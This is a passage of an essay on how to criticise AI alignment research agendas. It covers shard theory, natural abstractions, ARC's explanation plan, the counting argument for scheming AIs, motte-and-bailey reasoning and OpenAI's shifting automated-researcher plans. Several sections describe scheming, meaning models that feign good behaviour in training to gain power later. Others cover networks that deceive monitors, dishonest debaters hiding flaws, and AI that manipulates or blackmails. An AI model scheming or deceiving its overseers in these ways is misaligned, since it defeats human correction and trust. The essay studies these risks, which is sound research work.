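According to shard theory, training gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. A baby who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which makes the baby reach for a nearby bottle. Turner and Pope hoped that people who understood how rewards produce shards could train an AI to have good values.

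The existing introductions were long and aimed at beginners. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, the doctoral student at Russell's centre who had sided with Yudkowsky, condensed the theory into nine theses and gave his opinion of each. He warned that he was not a member of the group and was probably misrepresenting it in places.

| Thesis | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made up of shards | Agents need finer models, but shards may not be the right unit |
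| 2. Shards care about things in the agent's picture of the world, rather than sensations or reward | Capable agents do have such a picture |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Reinforcement does shape what happens inside agents |
| 4. Reward is a poor guide to what the agent ends up pursuing | Partly right, but training on many tasks favours agents that pursue reward |
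| 5. Shards that plan strategically will take control | Agents probably do become more goal-directed, perhaps by another route |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the network's design | Some dependence on experience is uncontroversial; unsure about design |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values through its rewards | Possible in principle, difficult in practice |
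| 8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a problem for alignment | Treating it as a separate problem is still useful |
| 9. Shard theory explains how people form values | Does not match his own experience, but he is no expert |

Some claims on the list are much bolder than others. Many researchers already accepted a weak form of the fourth, since the coin-collecting agent had learned a goal other than the one its reward described. The seventh is much bolder, and the hope of training an AI to have good values depends on it. Chan could offer evidence against it from four small networks trained on the same arithmetic task with the same examples, differing only in their random starting weights. The networks learned different internal methods. Three relied on four repeating wave patterns and one on three, while an earlier network had used five. If chance can change what a network learns this much, controlling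 its values through rewards may be hard, though this is only a hint because these networks were doing arithmetic and had no values. Chan also found that nobody had precisely defined a shard or given a way to find one inside a network.

Turner had talked with Chan about the theory before the list came out. In the discussion that followed, he criticized Chan's reasoning about the fourth thesis but not the wording of the list. Chan had argued that if developers select hard enough for agents that do well by some measure, they should expect agents that care about something like it. Turner compared this to a gunsmith who reasons that wolves with rifles would have a huge advantage, so wolves will evolve rifles. The advantage would be real, but the gunsmith has ignored which mutations are available to wolves. Turner and Chan were now disputing a stated claim. The corrections to Chan's account came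 from two other researchers, whose rival theories he had used for comparison. They told him that he had described their theories wrongly, and Chan agreed and added a link to one of the corrections.

Soon afterwards another researcher broke shard theory into separate claims, deliberately without reading Chan's list first. When two people independently find the same claim, it is probably in the sources. Both found the claims about reward and about dividing alignment into choosing an objective and getting the agent to adopt it. They differed over what a capable agent would be like. Chan wrote that strategic shards would take over. The other researcher listed a claim that advanced AI might not typically reason from outcomes, but was unsure what the claim was and reported that, according to Turner, nobody had published the exact version yet. More careful reading would not have helped, because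 the theory itself was incomplete here.

Nate Soares of MIRI offered Chan $3,000 for the list. He also suggested adding "security assumptions", the things a plan critically depends on, such as an AI being unable to tell whether it is still in training. Critics need these assumptions most, but proponents rarely list them.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth also wrote *The Field of AI Alignment*, in which he accused most alignment researchers of avoiding the hard problems. His own agenda starts from the idea that the world lends itself to certain summaries, or abstractions, and that very different minds will learn the same ones. A mouse running from a cat needs to track where the cat is heading but can ignore the movement of each hair, because those movements don't affect the mouse in a way it could predict. Almost any other creature with an interest in the cat would do the same. If AI systems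 share people's concepts, it should be easier to direct them towards things people care about.

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reconstructed Wentworth's agenda from his posts, checked their understanding with him in person and showed him a draft. They separated two hypotheses that readers tended to treat as one. The universality hypothesis is that many minds and machines learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is the mathematical claim that natural abstractions are information repeated in many parts of a system. For instance, people can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but they can learn almost nothing about a distant patch from the speed of a single atom.

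They divided these hypotheses into nine smaller claims, several of which Wentworth's usual account leaves out. One is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A gear has a speed and a temperature, and a mind could in principle track any mixture of the two. If every mixture served equally well, two minds might each track a slightly different one, and saying that they share concepts would mean little.

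Laying out the claims let Jenner and colleagues check them against Wentworth's theorems, and they found little direct support for many of the main ones. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. But his theorem doesn't address the size of the summary. It also describes what happens at infinite distance, while the abstractions people use work at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise by the time you reach another galaxy.

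The definitions also depend on how someone chooses to describe a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If a physicist records their positions, the description contains redundant information, because each position carries some information about the other. If the physicist instead records their centre of mass and the distance between them, an equally ordinary choice, the redundancy disappears.

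Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that a proof he had mentioned in a 2022 update had turned out to be wrong, and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the statement it was meant to prove was false. No reader of his posts could have known this, so a critic who quoted the update accurately would still have attacked a superseded version of his views.

In his public reply, he accepted much of the criticism. He fully agreed that the theory needed to cover how minds represent abstractions and what happens at finite distances, and said he had been working on both. He admitted that "basically proven" was too strong. He defended his choice of variables, arguing that physical influences travel locally and that this gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. He also defended his informal style, arguing that researchers should add formality only when they have found the right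 kind, and that academics formalise too early because it makes their work easier to defend.

Jenner and his co-authors had not realised from the posts that Wentworth saw his proofs as sketches that still needed the right formal setting. Most of his writing had suggested to them that a large part of the theory was done, and he had once estimated that its core was 80% complete. They had read the posts correctly, but Wentworth had never written down how confident readers should be in his claims. He conceded that the finite case had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts.

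In a later review of the work, one of the three was proud of the breakdown into claims and stood by the criticisms, but regretted not stating more sharply their main disagreement, that Wentworth's writing was wildly too optimistic. The long list of specific gaps hadn't made that clear. The breakdown didn't settle what the hypothesis means either. In a later discussion, a reader was baffled that a defender didn't count systems with different abstractions as evidence against the hypothesis, since most accounts, including the breakdown, say that many systems converge on similar abstractions. The reader proposed that everyone stop using the name and say what they believe about the world. A critic's summary becomes a canonical statement only if the proponents adopt it and hold themselves to it.

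### Inside the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, did publish its plans. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* names three major challenges: defining mathematically what counts as an explanation, finding specific enough explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a given case of a behaviour has the expected explanation. It calls the second the natural candidate for the main technical risk. In October 2024, ARC published an overview of how its projects fitted together.

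David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025, and found that many of the questions the team argued about were not in any public text. He volunteered to write them up but kept putting it off, because he could never present the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and his colleague Mark Xu, who had the fullest view of it. He set down his understanding in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) after he had quit and become sceptical. He warned that he had probably misrepresented some things, even though he had been in daily contact with the team for more than a year.

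As Matolcsi describes the plan, a computer would search for an explanation of a neural network's behaviour while the network is being trained. No person would understand the explanation, which would be as large and intricate as the network, but other programs could use it. One program would raise an alarm when the explanation for the network's good behaviour differed from the usual one, perhaps because the network was deceiving people. Another would estimate the chance of a disaster too rare to show up in tests.

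Matolcsi's main worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. The search has to accept such facts, which the team called empirical regularities, as given. But if it also accepts as given that the network behaves well whenever people ask it to, it has explained nothing that matters, because a deceptive network behaves well too. Matolcsi noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, and he came to suspect that these were the central problem and that the team was avoiding it. He recalled that colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10% to 20% chance of success, and he put it much lower.

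A researcher at the centre replied that Matolcsi had described the plan, the common objections and the usual responses well. He personally placed more hope in a nearer goal, a formal theory of explanation that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. At first he thought this might largely avoid the problem. After more thought and discussion with colleagues, he wrote that Matolcsi was "basically right" that no realistic use of the theory in alignment could avoid it.

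In 2026 a researcher who had returned to the centre answered again. He said the team no longer took as given any fact that follows from computation alone. For example, it now expected to predict how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. It accepted empirical regularities only for facts about the outside data. He also said the team no longer needed to decide which facts deserved space in the explanation, which had been another of Matolcsi's worries. It was looking for a single explanation, roughly as large as the network, that would help a program answer typical questions about the network. He called the new answers bolder and easier to refute, and thought this was good news because the team would succeed or fail sooner. Matolcsi thanked him but said he was by then too far from the work to respond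 in detail.

The same researcher remarked that Matolcsi had taken a risk on this point because the centre hadn't had a clear view of it in 2025. Critics usually worry about making an agenda look weaker than it is, but a reconstruction can also make it look more settled by specifying things its proponents haven't decided. Matolcsi reduced this danger by saying which parts were his own guesses.

### A shared record

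Few critics can spend a year inside an organisation, but they can start with the Shallow Review, a yearly survey of active agendas in technical AI safety, first published in November 2023. It uses the same fields for each agenda so that readers can compare them. Its entry on *Natural abstractions*, for example, classifies the general approach as "cognitive" and the target case, meaning how bad a situation the work is meant to handle, as "worst case". The entry also lists related ideas, four researchers, critiques, recent outputs and an estimate that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full-time. The critiques and outputs are the most useful fields for a critic because together they show whether an objection is older than the latest version of the work.

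The editors call the survey shallow because they are not specialists in most of what it covers and spend only an hour or two on each entry. They rely on researchers and other readers to point out mistakes. The third edition appeared in December 2025. An edition can be nearly a year out of date before the next one replaces it, which is a long time for an agenda like ARC's.

The survey shows who works near an idea, but not what each of them has agreed to. The outputs it lists under natural abstractions include a paper by Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and others on whether different AI models come to represent the world in the same way. That question bears directly on the universality hypothesis, but the paper doesn't commit its authors to Wentworth's plan, so a critic can't cite it as evidence that they endorse the plan. A critic can still use the survey to find the texts and the people.

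### How soon should researchers commit to definitions?

Wentworth's defence of his informal style is persuasive. If researchers define a concept before they understand it, they may spend years proving things about the wrong concept while critics spend those years refuting it. Turner could have defined a shard neatly in 2022, but he hadn't yet confirmed by experiment that real networks contain anything like one. He later found evidence of shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

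Jenner and colleagues argue that if a claim has many possible formal readings, a critic has to refute every one of them, while a single counterexample is enough against a precise claim. Wentworth had written that he would leave certain subtleties to some mathematician who might come along later. Jenner and his co-authors ended up stating the agenda they were criticizing, and were the first to give full proofs of two of Wentworth's main theorems, about a year and a half after he published them.

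A claim can be precise enough to refute long before anyone has the right definitions. Lakatos's best-known example comes from geometry. Euler observed in the 1750s that for a solid such as a cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6. Mathematicians found exceptions before they had agreed on a definition of the solids he meant. A square picture frame made of four bevelled bars gives 16 − 32 + 16, which is 0. The exceptions helped them work out which definition they needed. Similarly, Turner could have said in 2022 which result in a small network would count against the seventh thesis, without first defining a shard.

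Jenner and his co-authors also had a practical reason for writing. Many junior researchers were excited about natural abstractions, and some had too rosy a picture of the agenda's progress. A vague idea harms nobody while it stays in a researcher's notebook, but once newcomers are choosing careers by it or funders are paying for it, its proponent should be able to say in ordinary words what the agenda claims, which parts have support and which are hopes. Wentworth could have done this without any new mathematics, since he told his critics most of it when they asked.

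## How can an agenda claim much in one place and little in another?

Wentworth sounded more confident in his posts than he was, and he said so when Jenner and his co-authors asked him. A dispute is harder to settle when people switch between a confident and a cautious version of a claim. A critic who attacks the confident version is told that nobody holds it, then later finds it in a talk or a funding appeal.

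### A castle with two parts

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named this move after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but hard to capture. The bailey is the land around it, where people want to live, protected only by a ditch or similar barrier. Under heavy attack the defenders retreat to the tower, and they return to the bailey when the raiders give up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim someone wants to make, and the motte is a duller claim they can defend.

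One of Shackel's examples in his attack on postmodernist philosophers is Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality*. Berger and Luckmann explain early on that they mean the social construction of belief. Hardly anyone denies that people construct their beliefs, but the title implies the much stronger claim that people construct reality.

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea. His Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) applies it to people who are certain that a technological "singularity" is coming. When challenged, they define the singularity as a time when technology is too strange to imagine, which sounds likely enough. The rest of the time, they use the word for a specific scenario of explosive growth in machine intelligence, which needs far more evidence.

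The move therefore uses one phrase or label for two claims of different strength, then returns to the stronger claim once the challenge has passed. A post at Econlib (2014) quotes the philosopher John Searle describing it as "moving from the preposterous to the platitudinous and then back to the preposterous". Without the return, the retreat to the weaker claim is only a concession, like the one Nanda's team made when it gave up on complete reverse engineering.

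Shackel added two refinements in 2014 on the blog Practical Ethics. First, the shared phrase need not have two meanings, because the strong and weak claims may belong to the same doctrine. Second, a doctrine can't be a fallacy, since it isn't an argument. The fallacy is to offer reasons for the weak claim (the motte) as if they supported the strong one (the bailey).

### The counting argument for scheming

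An AI schemes, as Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word, if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, set out the counting argument for expecting this:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to want the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
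2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it has a reason to do well in training now, assuming that scheming is a good way to get power.
3. So there are "more" schemers that do well in training than non-schemers.
4. "So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer." (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights.)

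Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument and did not rely on it. He pointed out that most arrangements of car parts aren't a working car, yet people build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose, to use his made-up ratio, there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the number of goals still possible, 100 extra steps would cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. It is also unclear what to count. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is little evidence of where Bob had dinner, because Bob may prefer Mexican food.

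He was moved by a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so without a strong reason to think that training won't select a schemer, the possibility "should be getting substantive weight". He called this version "unprincipled and informal", and suspected he might find it persuasive partly because people around him took scheming seriously.

### The critique and the replies

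Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quoted the strict version and answered it with a parody. In the parody, a network that generalises has to behave in a specific way on examples it hasn't seen, while one that memorises its training examples can do anything there. So there are "more" networks that memorise, and developers should expect to get one.

Researchers counted the possibilities for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. The network trained on 992 problems. Of all the assignments that get those 992 right, the share that get even half of the other pairs right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add. Training doesn't sample at random from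 the assignments that fit the examples, so counting them doesn't show which one it will produce.

This is a good objection to the strict argument, but Carlsmith had already made much the same one. After reading a draft, he told Belrose and Pope that he found the hazy argument the most compelling. They added a short reply with another parody, in which a network has many ways to memorise, so memorisation should get substantive weight too. Since networks generalise, Belrose and Pope concluded that the hazy argument fails in the same way.

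That reply is weaker. Researchers weren't foolish to take memorisation seriously before they had seen large networks generalise, and they changed their minds when the evidence came in. The hazy argument is meant to justify only this kind of provisional weight. The parody shows that such weight can turn out to be misplaced, but not that it was unjustified at the start.

Evan Hubinger, whom Carlsmith cites as someone who makes the counting argument, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, which are complete lists of answers, when they should have counted algorithms, which are ways of computing an answer. Suppose, for example, that every program is 20 binary digits long. One simple rule takes 10 digits to write and leaves 10 free, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, programs follow it. A hundred complicated rules take 18 digits each and leave 2 free, so 4 programs follow each of them, or 400 in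 all. The complicated rules outnumber the simple one by 100 to 1, but a program chosen at random follows the simple rule 72% of the time. When applied to algorithms, the counting argument predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody doesn't refute it.

A commenter under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* explained why this way of counting may still favour schemers. A program that must contain "the goal is helpfulness" has to specify more digits than one that contains "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance. This argument works only if the AI is already capable of long-term deception, so that it would do well in training whatever its goal was. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith estimated that this reasoning would use about 0.1% of a model's computation, while a simpler goal would save no more than 0.0001% of its weights.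 He concluded that the extra computation probably outweighs the saving, which counts against scheming.

The deepest disagreement is over whether an AI has goals that can be counted. Belrose and Pope think an AI learns many habits for different situations, and its "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour. If they are right, an AI's goal can't be treated as a draw from a list of possible goals, however the list is weighted. Carlsmith had considered AIs whose motives are tangled in this way, and thought it would be harder for training to turn one into a schemer.

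### Was the critique aimed at a real claim?

Both sides could cite passages that supported their reading. Hubinger had called his argument a counting argument and had said that there are more "Pascals" (his nickname for schemers, after Blaise Pascal, who recommended belief in God as a good bet) than other models. A defender of the critique asked why the number of Pascals would matter unless Hubinger thought each kind of model was about equally likely. Someone on the other side had told the critics several times, including in comments on the draft, that Hubinger never meant to count functions. People who make such arguments talk about "bits" and complexity relative to what a model already knows, and those terms make sense only for programs.

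| Version | Words that support it | Does the memorising parody refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: count the models and treat them as equally likely | "we should expect SGD to select a schemer" | Yes |
| Hazy: many routes lead to scheming, so take it seriously | "should be getting substantive weight" | No, but it is a warning |
| Weighted: count programs, so that simple ones have more copies | "bits", "complexity" | No |

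Belrose and Pope did not invent the strict version, since they quoted it from Carlsmith's report. But they presented it as a central reason to expect scheming, when Carlsmith had rejected it in the same report, and they hardly dealt with Hubinger's version. They also claimed to have surveyed the main arguments for scheming, but they left out two that Carlsmith makes about the route training takes. In one, training happens to give an AI a long-term goal, and the AI begins to scheme once it understands that it is being trained. In the other, turning an AI into a schemer is the easiest way for training to improve its score. (The second relies partly on how common schemer-like goals are, and Carlsmith thought that something like the counting argument lay behind most arguments for scheming.)

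Carlsmith gave the two versions different names and said which one he believed, so he wasn't using a motte-and-bailey either. His estimate of about 25%, for a goal-directed AI that understands its own training, doesn't depend on the strict version. Hubinger defended a version stronger than the hazy argument and more careful than the strict one, and nothing in the exchange shows him going back to the strict one afterwards.

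The shared name does let other people switch between the versions. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader took "counting argument" to mean an inference like "most lottery tickets lose, so yours will", which requires every ticket to have the same chance. Another replied that the argument works for any sensible weighting. The first answered that the term is very confusing if it covers any correct argument about probability, and the second said he had never much liked the term. In 2026, the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* still gave the strict version, explaining that when there are many more of one thing than another, people are much more likely to get the first unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise.

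### Helpful for alignment, or only for weak systems?

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, made a broader complaint in a draft that he later posted to a forum. It covered interpretability tools, amplification (AI assistants help people judge hard questions) and adversarial training (developers look for inputs that make a system misbehave and train it on those). Shlegeris thought that even if all these methods worked well, together they might not produce superintelligent systems that were both safe and able to compete with unsafe ones. He still thought the research was worth doing, but complained that the people who do it "often equivocate" between calling it really helpful for alignment and admitting that the methods might work only for weaker systems.

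He named nobody and quoted no text, so a reader can't check the complaint. He also offered an innocent explanation, that many of these researchers probably disagreed with him about the flaws. A researcher who calls amplification helpful without giving a warning may not believe there is anything to warn about.

His own reasons for continuing the research show how many things "useful" can mean. The methods might be good enough for slightly superhuman systems, which could then take over the alignment work. Researchers might develop them into a better method or learn practical lessons from them. Or more capable systems might happen to think in ways that suit the methods. If the first or last reason is correct, a company might one day rely on the methods, but the other two justify only more research. Proponents who call a method "useful for alignment" should say which reason they mean, or an optimistic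 reader will assume the most ambitious one.

### Telling an innocent shift from a motte-and-bailey

Different people may hold the strong claim and the weak one. The dispute over RLHF, for example, involved claims that it was a component of a solution, a baseline, and a complete solution, though no leading proponent made the last claim. A speaker may also use a vague phrase without noticing that it covers two claims, or may have changed their mind. Dated texts by the same person help to tell these cases apart.

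| Explanation | What a critic would find |
|---|---|
| Different people | Each person's claim stays the same from one text to the next |
| Honest vagueness | When somebody asks, the speaker chooses one meaning and keeps to it |
| A change of mind | The weak claim comes later, and the strong one does not come back |
| Motte-and-bailey | One person makes the strong claim, then the weak one when challenged, then the strong one again |

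The order and timing of the texts matter. If someone makes a strong claim in 2021 and a weak one in 2025, they have probably learned something. If they make the strong claim in a fundraising letter in March, the weak one in a debate in April and the strong one again in May, they need to explain why the claim changed.

Critics can also ask which claim the conclusion depends on. Suppose the forecast auditors, the invented group whose agents must predict the effects of their actions, say in every debate that forecasts merely help to find bugs, but in the same year ask a government to let companies release any agent that passes a forecast audit. Only the strong claim would justify that rule, so they are relying on it even if they never state it. A critic who had seen a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay had a similar worry about counting arguments, because lobbyists and activists were taking policy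 proposals to Washington that seemed to him to rest on unsound reasoning. To support that charge, he would have to show which proposal depended on the strict version of the argument.

This test can also clear researchers of claiming much in one place and little in another. When a commenter suggested weaker and weaker meanings of "full understanding" to Gao, it was unclear how ambitious his research programme was, but his published results about small circuits didn't depend on which meaning he intended.

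### Vague on purpose?

A group that needs money has a reason to keep its claims vague, so that they sound ambitious to donors and careful to reviewers. If funders reward visible results whether or not they are useful, as *The Field of AI Alignment* argues, researchers also have a reason to exaggerate small results. But these incentives don't prove that anybody acted on them. To show that, a critic would need a grant proposal and a paper that make incompatible claims about the same work, or a message in which someone explains the choice of wording. Neither the exchange over counting arguments nor Shlegeris's draft contains such evidence.

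A vague slogan can also hold a coalition together, because people who agree on little else can endorse it. Shackel describes how this becomes a trick without anyone changing position: believers advance the bailey "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte". In alignment, a researcher who says only that scheming deserves attention might provide cover for an activist who says it is nearly certain. The researcher is responsible if they share a platform with the activist and never correct the stronger claim, but surely not if they have never heard of the activist.

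Segerie once feared that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. A researcher with that fear could reasonably leave out how a method works, but they can still say how much they expect it to achieve. "We think this would catch most deceptive systems, and we won't explain how" is frustrating, but it is a definite claim that critics can hold the researcher to later.

Other people settle on the modest claim for personal reasons. One reader of Shlegeris's draft wrote that they couldn't bear to think about choosing goals for a machine that would determine the future of the whole universe, but could think about making language models honest. Someone who works on the smaller problem for this reason isn't hiding anything, as long as they don't describe it as the larger one.

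### A charge that is easy to abuse

Alexander noted, crediting a friend who he thought was Rob Bensinger, that a motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of a weak man. The critic replaces a position with a weaker one to attack, while the proponent replaces it with one that is easier to defend. The two sides can therefore accuse each other of these tactics forever without saying anything about AI. In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, the philosophers Boudry and Braeckman describe skilled pseudoscientists who make such accusations part of the trick, switching between versions of a theory and then accusing critics of misrepresenting it.

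Shackel's account encourages people to misuse the motte-and-bailey diagnosis. He offered his terms as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal" and wrote that such a diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine. The blog post *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016) lists the "invariably fatal" claim among the strong claims that obscurities in his discussion complicate. A correct diagnosis shows that a doctrine's proponents have argued badly, but the bailey may still be true. For example, an AI company might argue deceptively in every debate about scheming, and its AI systems might still scheme.

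He also held that critics may accuse a whole doctrine of shifting between strong and weak claims even when different people make them, as long as all of them say they adhere to it. That may be fair to a small philosophical school. But an alignment agenda can have hundreds of people working on it and thousands more talking about it, and some of them will always claim too much while others claim very little. The accusation would then apply to every popular agenda, so it wouldn't help anyone judge a particular one.

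The accusation does the most damage when a critic uses it against people who have just conceded something. If critics had only accused Nanda's team of retreating to the motte, other groups would have learned to keep quiet about their failures. A critic can wait to see whether the strong claim comes back and, in the meantime, follow Alexander's advice to drop the disputed word and ask about the thing itself. For the counting argument, a critic could ask a proponent how likely they think a particular kind of training is to produce a schemer, and how much lower their estimate would be without the argument.

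## What if the agenda changes faster than anyone can criticise it?

A critic who waits to see whether a strong claim comes back may find that its proponents have replaced the whole plan. Refereed criticism is especially slow, because review adds months to the time spent writing. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, closed submissions in mid-May 2025 and announced its decisions in mid-September. In those four months Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, xAI released Grok 4 and OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out before the conference met in December. A paper that tested the newest models at the deadline was therefore at least three major releases behind at acceptance and six behind by the conference.

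Forum posts are quicker, but they can still be late. OpenAI published a plan for alignment research on 24 August 2022. By early December, someone at OpenAI had replied to a forum post, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, saying they were "very excited to see more critiques of our approach". One critique followed on 30 December and another on 18 January 2023, four and nearly five months after the plan. On 5 July OpenAI announced a new plan. A critic who began a paper in January, submitted it in May and heard back in September would have received the decision two months after that announcement.

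### Four kinds of revision

Whether an old critique still applies depends on what the proponents changed. The forecast auditors, for example, could revise their agenda in four ways:

- A fix prompted by evidence. After the unannounced file deletion, the group extend their forecasts from minutes to a day. Objections to short forecasts lapse, and a critic who predicted the failure deserves credit.
- A narrowing of scope. The group stop claiming that the method works on superhuman agents. Critics of that claim were right, and they should check which of their other objections still matter.
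- A change of name. Forecast auditing becomes "anticipatory oversight", and every objection carries over.
- A new goal in place of the old. The group now sell forecasts to insurers. Old objections may no longer apply, but the group still have to explain what became of the goal they dropped.

A single announcement can mix several of these, as OpenAI's did.

### August 2022: an AI that helps with alignment

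In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike and two colleagues wrote that nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very hard. They proposed to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. People would gradually shift from doing the research to reviewing it. The system would need human-level ability only in the relevant areas, which they expected would make it easier to align than a general one.

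OpenAI listed weaknesses in its own agenda. It was investing too little in interpretability and in robustness (making systems behave well under unusual or hostile conditions), and the weakest model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.

Critics pressed that last point, arguing that an AI able to do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and so might speed up the danger more than the remedy. Leike had granted this in March 2022, before OpenAI published the plan, because the daily work in the two fields is so similar. John Wentworth argued in early 2023 that people who can't tell good alignment research from bad will accept whatever looks good, so they still need to understand the problem even with an AI's help. The January 2023 critique "OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T." took its title from a management acronym for goals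 that are, among other things, measurable and tied to a date.

### July 2023: four years to solve superintelligence

In the next plan, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on a vast scale, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To check the first such researcher, the team planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

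OpenAI's new agenda kept the main bet of its 2022 one under a different name. The automated tests partly fixed the neglect of interpretability and robustness that Leike and his colleagues had admitted, though no experiment had forced the change. The target also moved from artificial general intelligence to systems far beyond it, a new goal because it needs new arguments. In 2022 OpenAI had said that a solution that would work however capable AI became was very difficult to find, and had proposed a more pragmatic approach. A year later it was optimistic about solving superintelligence alignment by July 2027, though it said that success wasn't guaranteed.

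Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the commitment and the stated willingness to change course, but doubted the plan. He thought a human-level alignment researcher would be a general intelligence that could also do research to make AI more capable. If each system aligned the next, he expected errors to build up as in a game of telephone. Nora Belrose asked why OpenAI didn't work directly on the training and testing methods, since building the researcher was "just capabilities". Connor Leahy, the head of another AI company, summed up the plan as building a general AI in four years and then telling it to solve alignment.

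Mowshowitz couldn't decide how unfair Leahy's summary was. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the host described the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and then using it to solve the rest. Leahy left out "trustworthy", the part OpenAI's three steps were about. Leahy can reasonably doubt that those steps would work, but his summary makes it look as if OpenAI hadn't thought of them.

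When Yudkowsky asked how the team would know it was failing, Leike said they would watch progress on each part of the research, how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and how quickly the technology developed. Mowshowitz thought the GPT-5 test "fatal", because the project rested on the assumption that success with current models might not carry over to far more capable ones.

Someone else raised the obfuscated arguments problem, where a dishonest AI system in a debate can build an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Leike replied that there had never been good reason to believe that debate and similar methods would scale indefinitely, and that he didn't expect the problem to get in the way of alignment research for some time. So an argument that debate fails for superintelligence is correct by Leike's own account, but it would have missed his plan, which needed debate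 to work only up to roughly human level.

### 2024: the team ends

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, as Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) pointed out. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

This fits none of the four kinds, because OpenAI closed the team without putting a revised plan in place. Critics can fairly say that the company did not keep its commitment, but the closure is not evidence that an AI could never do alignment research, because the team was short of computing power and had not tested the idea.

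### 2026: an automated AI researcher

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI set two new target dates in October 2025. By September 2026 it wanted an AI system that could help with research about as well as an intern, and by March 2028 one that could do much more of a researcher's job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had met the first target. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

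OpenAI's goal has changed since 2023, when its automated researcher was supposed to work on alignment. It now wants one that advances deep learning and alignment together, and adds that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It mentions the dates it set the previous autumn but not the four-year goal of 2023, which would still have ten months to run.

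The standard of success changed too. In 2023, OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. In 2026, it reported meeting its goal "according to our measurements", which include an AI classifier's labels of which tasks succeeded. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

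OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and that such self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. On the same day, its chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). According to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

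In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary with the same title, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the warning and repeated his 2023 objection that an automated alignment researcher looks very much like a self-improving system. He read Pachocki as still counting on such researchers in the end. More people now share the worry. In interviews that Lermen (2026) cites, 20 of 25 leading researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

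| Objection | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that does alignment research can also speed up AI in general | Applies, and Leike granted the risk | Applies | Applies most directly, since OpenAI now wants both |
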